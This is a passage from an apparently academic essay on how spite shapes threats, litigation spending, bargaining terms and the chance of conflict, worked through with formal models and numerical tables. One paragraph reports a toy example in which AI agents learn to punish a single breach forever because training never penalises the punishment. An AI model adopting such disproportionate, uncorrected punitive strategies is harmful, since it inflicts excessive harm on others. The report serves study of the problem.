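| 0.2 | 2 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1.25 | 6.25 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 20 |

Doubling A's spite doubles the harm to B and quadruples the cost to A.

A threat of fixed size is credible only if α is at least k/h. With this cost function, the first units of harm cost almost nothing, so even slight spite makes some harm worthwhile. But A may do less harm than it threatens. Suppose α is 0.5 and A threatens a harm of 10, which would cost it 5. This threat is just credible, but if B refuses, A would rather inflict a harm of 5 and gain 1.25, so B should expect a harm of 5 whatever A announces.

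When A can choose how much harm to do, a B with no spite will pay up to 10α, so every increase in A's spite lets A demand more. With a fixed harm, spite beyond the threshold doesn't raise the most that B will pay.

With other cost functions, the damage can jump as α rises. If each unit of harm costs A 0.2, up to a maximum harm of 10, A does nothing when α is below 0.2 and does the full 10 when α is above it. If A instead has to spend 1 to get started, in addition to h²/20, it acts only when 5α² is at least 1, which means an α of at least about 0.45. At that threshold, A does a harm of about 4.5. In both cases, two agents with nearly the same spite weight can do very different amounts of damage.

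An agent that only wants compliance has no reason to threaten more harm than compliance requires. Suppose A is selfish and wants a payment of 4 from B, who has no spite. B will pay if refusing would bring it a harm of at least 4, so A needs only a contract that commits A to inflicting a harm of 4 if B refuses. If B had a spite weight of 0.5, A would have to threaten a harm of about 7.35, because a spiteful B will pay less to avoid a given harm.

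Without such a contract, a spiteful A does 10α of harm, however much it has demanded. At α = 0.2 the harm is 2, which is too little to make B pay 4. At α = 1 the harm is 10, two and a half times what is needed to make B pay 4.

A selfish A might still threaten more than 4 in case it has misjudged B, since it loses nothing if the threat works. The risk of having to carry out the threat limits how much A will threaten. If there is a one in ten chance that B will refuse whatever A threatens, A loses 0.08 on average by threatening 4 and 0.5 by threatening 10.

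If refusals never occur, nothing discourages excessive punishment. Macé and colleagues give a toy example in which AI agents learn to cooperate because each would punish a single breach forever. Nobody breaches during training, so no agent ever loses anything by punishing, and training doesn't make the punishment milder. They suggest that a similar failure may explain why people sometimes take disproportionate revenge.

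### When both sides choose what to spend

B can usually fight back, and the damage then depends on what both sides put into the fight. Mill and Stäbler model this as a lawsuit over a sum W. The plaintiff, A, and the defendant, B, decide at the same time how much to spend, e_A and e_B, and neither can spend more than W. The merit of the plaintiff's case is q, between 0 and 1. A wins with probability

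P = q·e_A/(q·e_A + (1 − q)·e_B)

If both spend the same amount, P equals q. Mill and Stäbler give both sides the same spite weight α, which is below 1.

Under the American rule, where each side pays its own costs, A's utility is

P·W − e_A − α[(1 − P)·W − e_B] = (1 + α)W·P − e_A − αW + α·e_B

A has no control over the last two terms. It therefore behaves like a selfish litigant competing for a prize of (1 + α)W. Another unit of spending raises P by q(1 − q)·e_B/(q·e_A + (1 − q)·e_B)², and A stops when (1 + α)W times this amount equals 1. B's condition is the same with the roles reversed, so both spend the same amount e. The denominator then reduces to e², which leaves (1 + α)W·q(1 − q)/e = 1, and therefore

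e = q(1 − q)·W·(1 + α)

Legal spending is highest in an evenly matched case and falls to zero when either side is sure to win. Spite raises spending by the same proportion however strong the case is, and only because it makes winning more valuable. A also gets satisfaction from B's legal costs, but this doesn't affect A's spending because A takes what B spends as given.

Some litigants spend far more than this model predicts. *Emotions in Civil Litigation* (Chen and Rodrigues-Neto, 2017) cites an American judge who recalled a divorce in which the husband spent millions to keep his wife from having a painting that sold for less than half a million. In an evenly matched case, spending four times the value of the prize would require a spite weight of 15 on both sides. The painting may have meant more to the couple than its price, or the husband may have found some way to make his wife pay for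 the fight.

The extra spending also affects settlement. Both sides together spend C = 2q(1 − q)·W·(1 + α). With equal spite, the bargaining range has width C(1 − α)/(1 + α), so the factor 1 + α cancels and the width is 2q(1 − q)·W·(1 − α). At q = 0.5 this becomes

W(1 − α)/2

The table compares this with the fixed-cost formula for W = 10, where each side would spend 2.5 without spite.

| α | Spending by each side | Range if spending stayed at 2.5 each | Range with chosen spending |
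|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 3.33 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3.75 | 1.67 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 4.75 | 0.26 | 0.5 |

At α = 0.5, the two sides can settle on any payment to A between 3.75 and 6.25. The fixed-cost formula gives a range only 1.67 wide because it leaves out the extra 2.5 they would waste in court. The range still shrinks to zero at α = 1, but moderate spite is less of an obstacle than with fixed costs. Suppose a deal needs a range at least one third as wide as the one without spite. Equal spite then rules out a deal once α exceeds 0.5 with fixed costs, or 0.67 with chosen spending.

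The same method works when only A is spiteful. A then spends 1 + α times as much as B. With W = 10, q = 0.5 and α = 0.5, A spends 3.6 and B spends 2.4, so A's chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The range of acceptable payments to A shifts from 2.5–7.5 to 4.4–8.4. Spite therefore improves A's position by making A harder to satisfy, as it does with fixed costs, and also by making A more likely to win.

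### When the loser pays

Under the English rule, the loser pays both sides' costs. Mill and Stäbler find that each side then spends either nothing or the full W. Suppose B spends W. If A spends nothing, it loses and has to pay B's costs, so its utility is −W − αW. If A also spends W, the winner ends up with W and the loser with −2W. A's average utility is then 3q(1 + α)W − (2 + α)W. Spending W is at least as good for A as spending nothing if

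q ≥ 1/(3(1 + α))

This threshold is 0.33 without spite and 0.22 when the spite weight α is 0.5. B's threshold is the same, with 1 − q in place of q. Two selfish litigants therefore both spend everything when q is between 0.33 and 0.67, while two with an α of 0.5 do so when q is between 0.22 and 0.78.

Under this rule, the two sides in an evenly matched case spend a total of 2W with or without spite. Spite affects spending in more lopsided cases. With W = 10 and q = 0.3, a selfish plaintiff gives up, so total spending is the defendant's 10. If both sides have a spite weight of 0.5, the plaintiff fights too, and total spending doubles to 20.

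In the first case, the defendant spends 10, although the plaintiff has given up and the defendant could win by spending almost nothing. A selfish defendant is indifferent to the amount, since the plaintiff pays either way. A spiteful defendant strictly prefers to spend the maximum, because every unit hurts the plaintiff and costs the defendant nothing, and would spend more if there were no limit. Mill and Stäbler set this limit to guarantee an equilibrium, and point out that real litigants can't spend endlessly either.

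The larger waste leaves more room for settlement. At q = 0.5 and W = 10, a trial uses up 20 whatever α is, so the fixed-cost formula applies. With α at 0.5, the settlement range is 20 × 0.5/1.5 = 6.67 wide, compared with 2.5 when each side pays its own costs.

Many legal systems make the loser pay only part of the winner's costs. Let f be that fraction. Chen and Rodrigues-Neto find that hostile litigants behave like selfish ones under a stronger cost-shifting rule, with f(1 + α) in place of f. If legal costs are proportional to effort, hostile litigants also spend 1 + α times as much as those selfish litigants would. In an evenly matched case with Mill and Stäbler's formula for winning, each side spends

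e = (1 + α)W/(4[1 − f(1 + α)])

With W = 10 and no cost-shifting, raising α from 0 to 0.5 increases each side's spending by half, from 2.5 to 3.75. With cost-shifting at f = 0.4, the same increase in spite more than doubles spending, from 4.17 to 9.38. In Mill and Stäbler's experiment, however, spite raised spending by a larger proportion when each side paid its own costs.

As f(1 + α) approaches 1, spending grows without limit. Chen and Rodrigues-Neto assume it does not exceed 1, so their results do not cover even slightly spiteful litigants under the full English rule. Mill and Stäbler can include that case because they cap spending.

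Partial cost-shifting also makes spite favour the side with the better case. That side is more likely to pass its costs on to its opponent, so spite gives it a larger incentive to spend, and its chance of winning rises. When each side pays its own costs, or the two cases are equally good, equal spite doesn't change either side's chance of winning.

Chen and Rodrigues-Neto distinguish hostility from the joy of winning, which a litigant can feel without caring what the opponent loses. Joy of winning raises spending, just as a larger prize would. But it doesn't strengthen the effect of cost-shifting or favour either side, because a litigant who only likes to win gets no satisfaction from making the loser pay. High spending alone is therefore weak evidence of spite. A better test would be whether litigants' spending responds more to a change in the cost-shifting rule than selfish litigants' spending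 does.

### Severe threats without spite

An agent can threaten severe harm without being spiteful. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended Nash's earlier theory of bargaining to cases where threats matter. In Nash's model, each side first declares what it will do if talks fail. The two then agree on an outcome and share what they gain by not carrying out the threats.

Suppose both sides are selfish and can freely pay each other. The threats would leave them with m_A and m_B, and the largest total they can reach by cooperating is s. If they share the saving equally, A ends up with

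m_A + (s − m_A − m_B)/2 = (s + m_A − m_B)/2

The threats do not affect s, so A chooses the threat that maximizes m_A − m_B, as an agent with a spite weight of 1 would.

In the example where a harm of h costs A h²/20, a selfish A therefore threatens a harm of 10. Carrying it out would leave A at −5 and B at −10. Settling saves them 15 in total. If they split that equally, A ends up at 2.5 and B at −2.5, so B pays A 2.5. B would have been at zero if nobody had made a threat. Treutlein points out more generally in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) that bargaining from chosen threats can produce worse outcomes than an equilibrium without a bargain.

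Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, show that this holds beyond Nash's theory. When two players know everything about the game and can pay each other, the main solutions in which players choose their threats all give the same result. They split any such game into two parts. In one, the players share the total equally, so both want it to be as large as possible. In the other, each tries to do better than the opponent. A player's value is half the largest total, plus or minus half the lead that the stronger player can secure.

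They illustrate this with two hot-dog vendors, who earn $1 and $2 per hot dog. Each can go to the airport, where customers want 40 hot dogs, or the beach, where they want 100. If both choose the same place, they split the sales equally. The largest total is $240, with the first vendor at the airport and the second at the beach. If each vendor tries to maximise the difference between its own earnings and the other's, both go to the beach and earn $50 and $100. Cooperation adds $90, and splitting this equally brings them to $95 and $145. The second vendor therefore pays the first $55 to stay at the airport. The threat to go to the beach costs neither vendor anything, because each would go there anyway if talks failed. So maximising the difference doesn't always mean hurting both sides.

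The solution accounts for the harm that carrying out a threat would do to the person who made it. *Cooperative Strategic Games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2017) extends the solution to many players and considers a regulator whose approval many people need to produce anything. The regulator's position is worth a quarter of the total output. If refusing approval without good reason would bring an expected punishment worth a fraction c of the lost output, the value of the position is multiplied by (1 − c)². An expected punishment worth half the lost output therefore reduces the position's value from 25% of total output to about 6%.

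These solutions may not describe how people bargain. Kalai and Kalai say that they are not trying to describe behaviour, and offer their solution mainly to arbitrators who want a fair and efficient outcome. Some writers also doubt that bargainers should reward threats at all. Diffractor's *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* proposes alternatives that depend less on threats, but treats the matter as an open question.

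### What spite adds when talks fail

In Nash's theory the two sides always agree, so the threats affect the terms but do no damage. The theory also requires a selfish A to be able to commit to its threat, because after a refusal A would rather do nothing than lose 5. Harsanyi and Selten, whom Kalai and Kalai quote, include this ability in their definition of bargaining with variable threats. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, think enforcement is much less of a problem when the two sides deal with each other repeatedly and can sign contracts.

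Spite therefore matters most when A cannot commit itself. If talks fail in that case, a spiteful A does 10α of harm and a selfish A does none.

If A can commit itself, spite may not make its threat more severe. When both sides are equally spiteful, with weights below 1, Nash's rule still divides the saving equally, so A still threatens a harm of 10. When only A is spiteful, the rule gives A more than half. At α = 0.5, A insists on at least a third of the saving and B would settle for none of it, so the rule gives A two thirds, the midpoint between these limits. A then gets (2s + m_A − 2m_B)/3, so it chooses its threat as if its spite weight were 2, which means a harm of 20.

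| A's spite weight | B's spite weight | Can A commit itself? | Harm if talks fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | No | 5 |
| 0 | 0 | Yes | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0 | Yes | 20 |
| 2 | 0 | No | 20 |

A selfish agent with a binding commitment can therefore do twice as much harm as an uncommitted agent with a spite weight of 0.5. However, a selfish agent loses 5 by carrying out a threat that does 10 units of harm, while an agent with a spite weight of 0.5 breaks even and one with a weight of 1 gains 5.

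### Why expected costs may not rise

Macé and colleagues note that spite "does not by definition increase the expected costs of conflict". They define spite by what an agent wants, and changing that does not by itself change what a fight destroys. In the base example, a fight costs the two sides 0.3 in total at any spite weight.

Damage rises with spite only if agents can do more harm and spite gives them a reason to. In the lawsuit model, equal spite on both sides always raises total spending when each side pays its own costs. With partial cost-shifting, Chen and Rodrigues-Neto can guarantee an increase only under certain conditions, such as fairly balanced cases or legal costs that rise steeply with effort. Otherwise, a litigant who is very likely to lose may cut spending by more than the opponent adds.

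Spite on one side can reduce total spending even when each side pays its own costs. Suppose W is 10 and the plaintiff has a very strong case, with q at 0.9. Without spite, each side spends 0.9. If the plaintiff alone has a spite weight of 0.5, it spends 0.96, but the defendant sees less point in resisting and spends only 0.64. The total falls from 1.8 to 1.6.

The expected loss also depends on how often fights happen. In the evenly matched lawsuit, a spite weight of 0.5 on both sides raises total spending from 5 to 7.5. The expected loss therefore rises by half if trials are as common as before, and falls only if spite makes trials more than a third less likely.

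## How spite changes the terms offered and the chance of a fight

Spite narrows the bargaining range, but that doesn't necessarily lead to more fights, because the two sides may settle on different terms. The change in terms is easiest to work out when neither side hides anything.

### The terms when nothing is hidden

As long as αβ is below 1, some division suits both sides, and Nash's bargaining solution picks one of them. It maximises the product of the two sides' gains over fighting. Let x_L be A's minimum and x_H be B's maximum. A share x then gives A a gain of (1 + α)(x − x_L) and B a gain of (1 + β)(x_H − x). The factors 1 + α and 1 + β are the same for every x, so the product is largest halfway between the two limits. When only A is spiteful, the midpoint is

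p + c_B − C/(2(1 + α))

which is 0.8 − 0.15/(1 + α) in the base example.

| α | β | Range | A's share at the midpoint | A's part of what peace saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.65 | 1/2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.70 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.65 to 0.8 | 0.725 | 3/4 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.60 | 1/3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.65 | 1/2 |

If A is spiteful, A therefore gets more of the prize without fighting, and B gets that much less. This also gives a selfish A a reason to pretend to be spiteful. But as with threats, spite gains A nothing if A can make one final demand.

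Spite has a similar effect when two players take turns proposing how to divide a pie and get nothing until they agree. Suppose each round of delay multiplies the value of the pie by δ. In the working form, a share x is worth (1 + α)x − α, which is negative if x is below α/(1 + α). The player would rather have no deal than such a share. Write a for α/(1 + α) and b for β/(1 + β). The first proposer, with weight α, then gets

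a + (1 − a − b)/(1 + δ)

In effect, each player first secures the smallest share it could tolerate, and they divide the rest as selfish players would. With δ at 0.5, the proposer's share is 0.67 without spite, 0.78 if only the proposer has a spite weight of 0.5, and 0.44 if only the opponent does. When delay barely reduces the value of a deal, they split the remainder equally, as in Nash's solution.

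Feng, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Bargaining Game with Altruistic and Spiteful Preferences*, also find that a player's share rises with its own spite and falls with its opponent's. In their richer model, a player's attitude also depends on how the opponent seems to be treating it.

Malice is a greater threat to settlement when a player gains from delay itself. Guha points out that spiteful players can still agree when they are almost perfectly patient, but malicious players who gain something from every round without a deal would not bargain at all. If such a player gains 0.1 per round and the discount factor δ is 0.9, never agreeing is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, as much as the whole pie.

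### Whether spite pays

In these bargains, the spiteful side ends up with more resources than it would otherwise get. Koçkesen, Ok and Sethi (1997), in *The Strategic Advantage of Negatively Interdependent Preferences*, ask how general this advantage is. They study symmetric games, in which no player starts ahead. Some players maximise only their own material payoff, while others also care how it compares with the average.

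With one such interdependent player, they prove that it earns strictly more than the others in two classes of games, provided it acts differently from them in equilibrium:

- **Strictly supermodular games.** When one player does more, the others gain more from doing more too. Price competition between firms with different products is usually of this kind.
- **Strictly submodular games with spillovers and a unique equilibrium.** When one player does more, the others gain less from doing more. Each player's action also has to affect the others in a consistent direction, always harming them or always helping them. Firms that compete by choosing how much to produce are the standard example.

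With several interdependent players, the results also require that players of the same type act alike and that, within a game, higher actions always go with higher payoffs or always with lower ones. Hehenkamp (2006) shows in *The strategic advantage of negatively interdependent preferences in action-monotonic games* that the advantage extends beyond these two classes.

In a symmetric, supermodular game between a selfish player and a spiteful player, the selfish player cannot earn more than the spiteful one in equilibrium. If it did, the spiteful player would switch to the selfish player's action, because copying it would raise the spiteful player's own earnings and close the gap between them.

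The theorem compares the spiteful player's earnings with its opponent's, not with what it would have earned without spite. Suppose two firms have no production costs and face a price of 12 minus their total sales. Without spite, each sells 4 and earns 16. If one firm has a spite weight of 1, it sells 6 and earns 18, while its rival cuts back to 3 and earns 9. At a weight of 5, the spiteful firm earns 13.5 and its rival 2.25, so the spiteful firm is far ahead of its rival but worse off than it would be without spite. If both firms have a weight of 1, each sells 6, the price falls to zero and neither earns anything.

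In the evenly matched lawsuit over a sum of 10, spite similarly gains the plaintiff much more in a settlement than it loses the plaintiff at trial. If only the plaintiff is spiteful, with a weight of 0.5, it expects 2.4 from a trial and the defendant expects 1.6. Without spite, each would expect 2.5. If they settle at the midpoint of the settlement range, the plaintiff gets 6.4 instead of 5.

Koçkesen and colleagues also show where the advantage fails. In their example, two players each decide whether to yield or press. They get 10 each if both yield and 1 each if both press. If only one presses, it gets 15 and the other gets 5. This game has more than one equilibrium, and in one the spiteful player yields and gets 5. In the working form, yielding to an opponent who presses is worth 5 − 15α to the spiteful player, and pressing back is worth 1 − α. Once α is above 4/14, or about 0.29, the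 spiteful player presses whatever the other does. A selfish opponent then yields, and the spiteful player gets 15. If α is above 0.29 for both players, both press and get 1.

Selection cannot eliminate a single spiteful newcomer in these games if people with higher material payoffs have more imitators or descendants and everyone plays against everyone else. In an application to delegation, Koçkesen and colleagues prove that the owner of a firm that competes on output would choose a manager whose pay depends partly on relative profit, even though the owner cares only about the firm's own profit. They set aside the objection that a rival may be unable to see the manager's contract.

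Delegation could be risky in the bargaining model. Suppose that A and B are selfish but each sends a negotiator whose spite the other side can see, and that the negotiators settle at the midpoint. A then receives a fraction (1 + a − b)/2 of what peace saves. Each side gains by choosing a more spiteful negotiator until αβ reaches 1, beyond which the negotiators would fight. Two selfish sides could therefore end up with negotiators who barely prefer peace.

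### When bargainers can choose their partners

So far A and B could deal only with each other. If other partners are available, a bargainer can lose its place in the deal because of its spite.

Suppose three players can divide a prize of 1 as soon as any two of them agree. In each round, chance picks one of the three to propose a division, and delay multiplies the prize by δ. The proposer needs only one partner, so it looks for the one who will accept less. If X is the share that a player can expect after a refusal, that player accepts any share of at least

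δX + (1 − δ)·α/(1 + α)

The second term is zero for a selfish player. Suppose one player has a spite weight of 0.5 toward the other two, who are selfish, and δ is 0.5. The selfish players accept 0.18 while the spiteful one requires 0.30, so the selfish players always choose each other. The spiteful player gets a share only when it proposes. On average it receives 0.27 and the others 0.36 each.

This penalty shrinks as the players become more patient. When δ is 0.9, the averages are 0.31 and 0.35, because the second term is smaller and a player whom the others often pass over will accept less. As δ approaches 1, all three averages approach one third. But with only two players, the spiteful player keeps its advantage however patient they both are.

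### One demand with hidden costs

With complete information, spite changes the terms but does not cause a fight unless αβ exceeds 1. That no longer holds when A must make a demand without knowing how much a fight would harm B.

Suppose A knows its own cost c_A and its chance of winning p, but knows only that B's cost c_B is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and c̄. A makes one demand, and if B refuses, they fight. For now, only A is spiteful.

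Suppose A demands p + t, where t is the amount it asks for beyond its chance of winning. B accepts if its cost is at least t and refuses otherwise, so the chance of a fight is f = t/c̄. Let r = c_A/c̄.

To find A's best demand, consider what happens if A asks for slightly more. With probability 1 − f, B accepts anyway. Each extra unit then goes from B to A, which is worth 1 + α to A. But some Bs who would just have accepted now refuse. When that happens, A loses the difference between its demand and the value of fighting in resources, t + c_A. These Bs were almost indifferent between settling and fighting, so the fight leaves them no worse off and gives A's spite nothing to enjoy. Raising the demand by one unit turns a fraction 1/c̄ of all Bs from acceptance to refusal. At the best demand, the gain and the loss balance:

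(1 + α)(1 − f) = (t + c_A)/c̄ = f + r

Solving for f gives

f = (1 + α − r)/(2 + α)

Spite raises the benefit of asking for more and leaves the cost unchanged, so A demands more and fights more often.

In the base example c_A is 0.1. If c̄ is 0.4, B's average cost is the familiar 0.2 and r is 0.25.

| α | A's demand | Chance of a fight | A's expected resources | B's expected resources | Expected waste |
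|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 37.5% | 0.656 | 0.278 | 0.066 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 50% | 0.650 | 0.250 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 58% | 0.639 | 0.235 | 0.126 |
| 2 | 0.875 | 69% | 0.617 | 0.220 | 0.163 |

Raising α from 0 to 1 nearly doubles the expected waste, mostly because fights become more common. It also lowers A's expected resources, because a selfish A already chooses the demand that gives it the most on average. A selfish owner making such a demand therefore has no reason to send a spiteful negotiator.

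All of these fights are avoidable in principle. When α is 0.5 and A demands 0.8, a B with a cost of 0.1 refuses. That B would have accepted a demand of 0.7, and A would have preferred 0.7 to fighting, since the least it would take from this B is about 0.57. They fight because A can't tell this B from one who would have conceded more.

Spite never lowers A's best demand, whatever the distribution of B's costs, because it adds to what A gains from a higher demand when B accepts. The percentages, however, depend on the uniform distribution. The formula also assumes that A's best demand is one that some Bs would accept and others would reject, which requires r to be below 1 + α, and that it does not exceed the whole prize. If p were 0.9 in the example, A would want more than the whole prize but could demand only all of it, and the chance of a fight would be 25% at any spite weight up to about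 1.3. Above that weight, A would rather fight than make a demand that B might accept.

### When the side receiving the demand is spiteful

Now suppose that A is selfish and knows B's spite weight β, but still doesn't know B's cost of fighting. B insists on a fraction β/(1 + β) of what peace would save, so A can get at most (c_A + c_B)/(1 + β) more than it would by fighting.

Let s be the amount by which A's demand exceeds what it could expect from a fight, p − c_A. B refuses if c_B is below (1 + β)s − c_A, which makes the chance of a fight

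f = [(1 + β)s − c_A]/c̄

If A raises its demand by a unit, it gains 1 whenever B still accepts. A fraction (1 + β)/c̄ of all Bs now refuses, and A loses s with each of them. These balance when 1 − f = (1 + β)s/c̄. The right side equals f + r, so

f = (1 − r)/2

B's spite, β, doesn't affect the chance of a fight. In the example, that chance is 37.5% whether β is 0, 0.5 or 1. As β rises across those values, A's demand falls from 0.75 to 0.67 and then 0.625.

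B's spite divides the most A could gain from each possible B by the same number, 1 + β. A's best response is to divide the gain it demands by 1 + β too, so the same Bs accept as before. This holds for any distribution of costs, as long as A knows β and can adjust its demand finely.

A's spite and B's spite narrow the settlement range equally but affect the risk of a fight differently. A spite weight of 1 on either side alone halves the range. When A makes the demand and B's cost is hidden, that weight raises the chance of a fight from 37.5% to 58% if it is A's, but leaves the chance unchanged if it is B's. These effects would be reversed if B made the demand and A's cost were hidden.

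B's spite does matter once A is spiteful too. A B that is indifferent between settling and fighting now accepts a loss of βs in its own resources in order to cost A an amount s. A takes satisfaction in that loss, so a refusal costs A only (1 − αβ)s in utility. The same steps give

f = [1 + α − (1 − αβ)r]/(2 + α − αβ)

| α | β | Width of the range at c_B = 0.2 | A's demand | Chance of a fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
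| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 37.5% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.625 | 37.5% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.83 | 58% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.72 | 58% |

When both weights are 0.5, A demands less than it would if both sides were selfish, but fights more often. A modest demand is therefore weak evidence that peace is likely. As αβ approaches 1, the chance of a fight approaches 100%.

### When the spite itself is hidden

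A could adjust its demand to B's spite because it knew β. Levine assumes, more realistically, that each person's weight on the other's income is private and varies across the population.

Suppose B's cost in the base example is known to be 0.2. A is selfish, but it doesn't know whether B is selfish or has a spite weight of 1. A selfish B will concede up to 0.8 and a spiteful one only 0.65. Let π be the proportion of spiteful Bs. If A demands 0.65, every B accepts. If it demands 0.8, only the selfish ones accept, and A expects 0.8(1 − π) + 0.5π = 0.8 − 0.3π. This is more than 0.65 when π is below one half.

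If a fifth of Bs are spiteful, A demands 0.8 and fights that fifth. If three fifths are spiteful, A demands 0.65 and never fights. More generally, A risks a fight whenever π, the share of Bs who are spiteful, is below β/(1 + β). Fights happen when spiteful opponents are too rare to be worth accommodating. If A could tell which kind of B it faced, there would be no fights in either case.

The side making the demand can also have hidden malice. Guha and Lavie study this in lawsuits where only the plaintiff knows how much a court would award and whether the plaintiff is malicious. In their main example, half of plaintiffs have weak cases, with expected damages of 30, and half have strong cases, with expected damages of 55. A trial costs the plaintiff 30 and the defendant 20. The plaintiff makes one demand, and if the defendant refuses, they go to trial.

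Without malice, weak plaintiffs demand 50 and strong ones demand 75, because these are the amounts a trial would cost the defendant. If the defendant always accepted 75, weak plaintiffs would demand it too, so the defendant accepts it only some of the time. A weak plaintiff gains nothing from a trial, so if the defendant accepts 75 with probability 2/3, a weak plaintiff who bluffs gets 50 on average, no more than it would get by demanding 50.

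Suppose now that all plaintiffs have a malice weight of μ. A trial is then worth 50μ to a weak plaintiff, who has less to fear from a refusal. The defendant has to refuse more often to deter bluffing. If P is the chance that it accepts 75, a weak plaintiff is indifferent when

50(1 + μ) = 75(1 + μ)P + 50μ(1 − P)

which gives P = 2/(3 + μ). This is 4/7 when μ is 0.5 and 1/2 when μ is 1.

In the full example, half of each group is malicious and the defendant can't tell which half. The defendant has to treat every demand for 75 as cautiously as if the plaintiff were malicious, or weak malicious plaintiffs would start to bluff. As a result, a strong plaintiff without malice expects less from demanding 75. Its expected payoff, 75P + 25(1 − P), falls from 58.3 when there is no malice to 53.6 when μ is 0.5.

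When μ reaches 1, the same plaintiff expects only 50, which it could get for certain by making a weak plaintiff's demand. When μ is above 1, it asks for less than its case is worth, which Guha and Lavie call "reverse-mimicking". Three of the four kinds of plaintiff now make the same low demand. A third of the plaintiffs making that demand have strong cases, so the defendant will pay up to 58.3 to avoid a trial, and they can raise their demand from 50 to 58.3. Since a weak malicious plaintiff now gets more by settling, it is less tempted to bluff, and the defendant can accept demands for 75 more often.

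Working out how many cases go to trial shows how differently hidden malice can affect settlement:

| Malice weight (μ) | Trials if the defendant can see malice | Trials if malice is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 0.5 | 19.0% | 21.4% |
| Just below 1 | 20.8% | 25% |
| Just above 1 | 20.8% | 8.3% |
| 2 | 23.3% | 10% |

Mild hidden malice leads to more trials because the defendant refuses demands from plaintiffs who have strong cases but no malice. Stronger hidden malice leads those plaintiffs to make demands the defendant always accepts. When malice has a weight of 2, only malicious plaintiffs with strong cases still go to trial, and there are fewer trials than if nobody were malicious.

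The sudden drop at 1 reflects a simple population with only two kinds of damages. Guha and Lavie also let damages vary continuously. With damages spread evenly from 30 to 80 and μ at 0.5, about 57.5% of cases settle when malice is visible and two thirds settle when it is hidden. In that equilibrium, the defendant accepts demands only up to 50. If damages instead run up to 120, the same formulas give settlement rates of about 40% with visible malice and 37% with hidden malice, because more plaintiffs have cases too strong to give up for 50. Guha and Lavie do not claim these are the only equilibria, so the model doesn't give a firm prediction even when all its numbers are known.

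It would also be hard to tell from a court record that malice was responsible. Guha and Lavie note that a plaintiff with a cheap lawyer affects the defendant in the same way as a malicious one. If a trial cost some plaintiffs 5 instead of 30, the defendant would have to refuse half of all demands for 75, just as when μ is 1.

### When a narrower range leads to more fights

When each side knows what the other will accept, a narrower range of possible settlements changes the terms but doesn't make a fight more likely. The same is true when the side making the demand is selfish and knows how spiteful the other side is, but not how much it would lose by fighting. Fights become more frequent when the side making the demand is spiteful and unsure how much the other would lose. Uncertainty about spite can make fights more or less frequent.

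A's spite can also make a guaranteed peace impossible, even if a mediator sets the terms instead of A. Suppose the mediator wants terms that B will accept whatever its cost of fighting, and that A prefers to fighting on average. If B's share depended on its cost, every B would claim the cost that brought the best share, so the terms must give every B the same share. A selfish B that loses nothing by fighting will let A have at most p, so the mediator can offer A no more than p.

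A accepts p only if its own cost is at least α times B's average cost, which means

α ≤ c_A/(average c_B)

In the base example, the limit is a weight of 0.5. With full information, the two could still settle above that limit, because B would pay extra for peace. When A can't tell how much extra a particular B would pay, asking for it risks refusal. If the two sides are equally spiteful, the limit falls to one third, although with full information they could settle at any weight up to 1.

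Bester and Wärneryd (2006), in *Conflict and the Social Contract*, reach a related result for two sides that are uncertain about each other's fighting potential. If a conflict would destroy little enough, any contract between them leaves some chance of conflict. They do not study spite, but a spiteful side behaves as though it had less to lose from a fight, so spite should make a contract that guarantees peace harder to find in their setting too.

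Real disputes usually allow more than one demand. *Delay or War in Crisis Bargaining?* (2008) analyses a model in which states can reach an agreement after some delay, so a refusal need not lead straight to war. As a rough check on the single-demand results, suppose that A can make one more demand after a refusal and that B did not expect it. A learns from the refusal that B's cost is below t, and applies the same rule to this smaller range. The chance of a fight falls from 37.5% to 6% for a selfish A, from 50% to 20% when α is 0.5, and from 58% to 31% when α is 1. The second demand prevents many fights, but a spiteful A is less cautious with it, so the gap between spiteful and selfish agents grows. If B foresees the second demand, it has more reason to refuse the first.

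## What experiments show about spite, settlement and fighting

The ultimatum game is a simple test of whether people carry out costly threats. One player demands part of $10, and the other either accepts what is left or refuses, in which case neither gets anything. A player who refuses an offer of y gives up y to cost the proposer 10 − y. A refusal is therefore a carried-out threat with k = y and h = 10 − y, and in the working form it is worthwhile if

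α ≥ y/(10 − y)

Levine used results from an experiment that Alvin Roth and colleagues ran in four countries. Players met a new opponent in each of ten rounds, and Levine looked only at the last round, when they had had time to learn the game.

| Amount demanded | Number of demands | Refused | Spite weight needed to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| About $5 | 37 | 0% | 1 |
| About $6 | 67 | 18% | 0.67 |
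| About $7 or more | 26 | 35% | 0.43 at $7 |

If fixed spite weights explained these refusals, about a third of people would have a weight of at least 0.43. But people with that weight should make large demands. A demand of $7 was accepted 65% of the time, so it is worth 0.65 × (7 − 0.43 × 3) = 3.71 to them, while a demand of $6 is worth only 3.43. Yet about half of all players demanded around $6. Levine therefore rejects fixed weights and instead uses the effective weight (α + r·β)/(1 + r), which also depends on the opponent's character. A value of r = 0.45 fits the data.

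Levine measures altruism, so his coefficients have the opposite sign to α. Converted to spite weights, his estimates are:

- **A spiteful group**, 20% of people, with a weight of 0.9.
- **A middle group**, 52% of people, with a weight of 0.22.
- **Altruists**, 28% of people, with a weight of −0.29.

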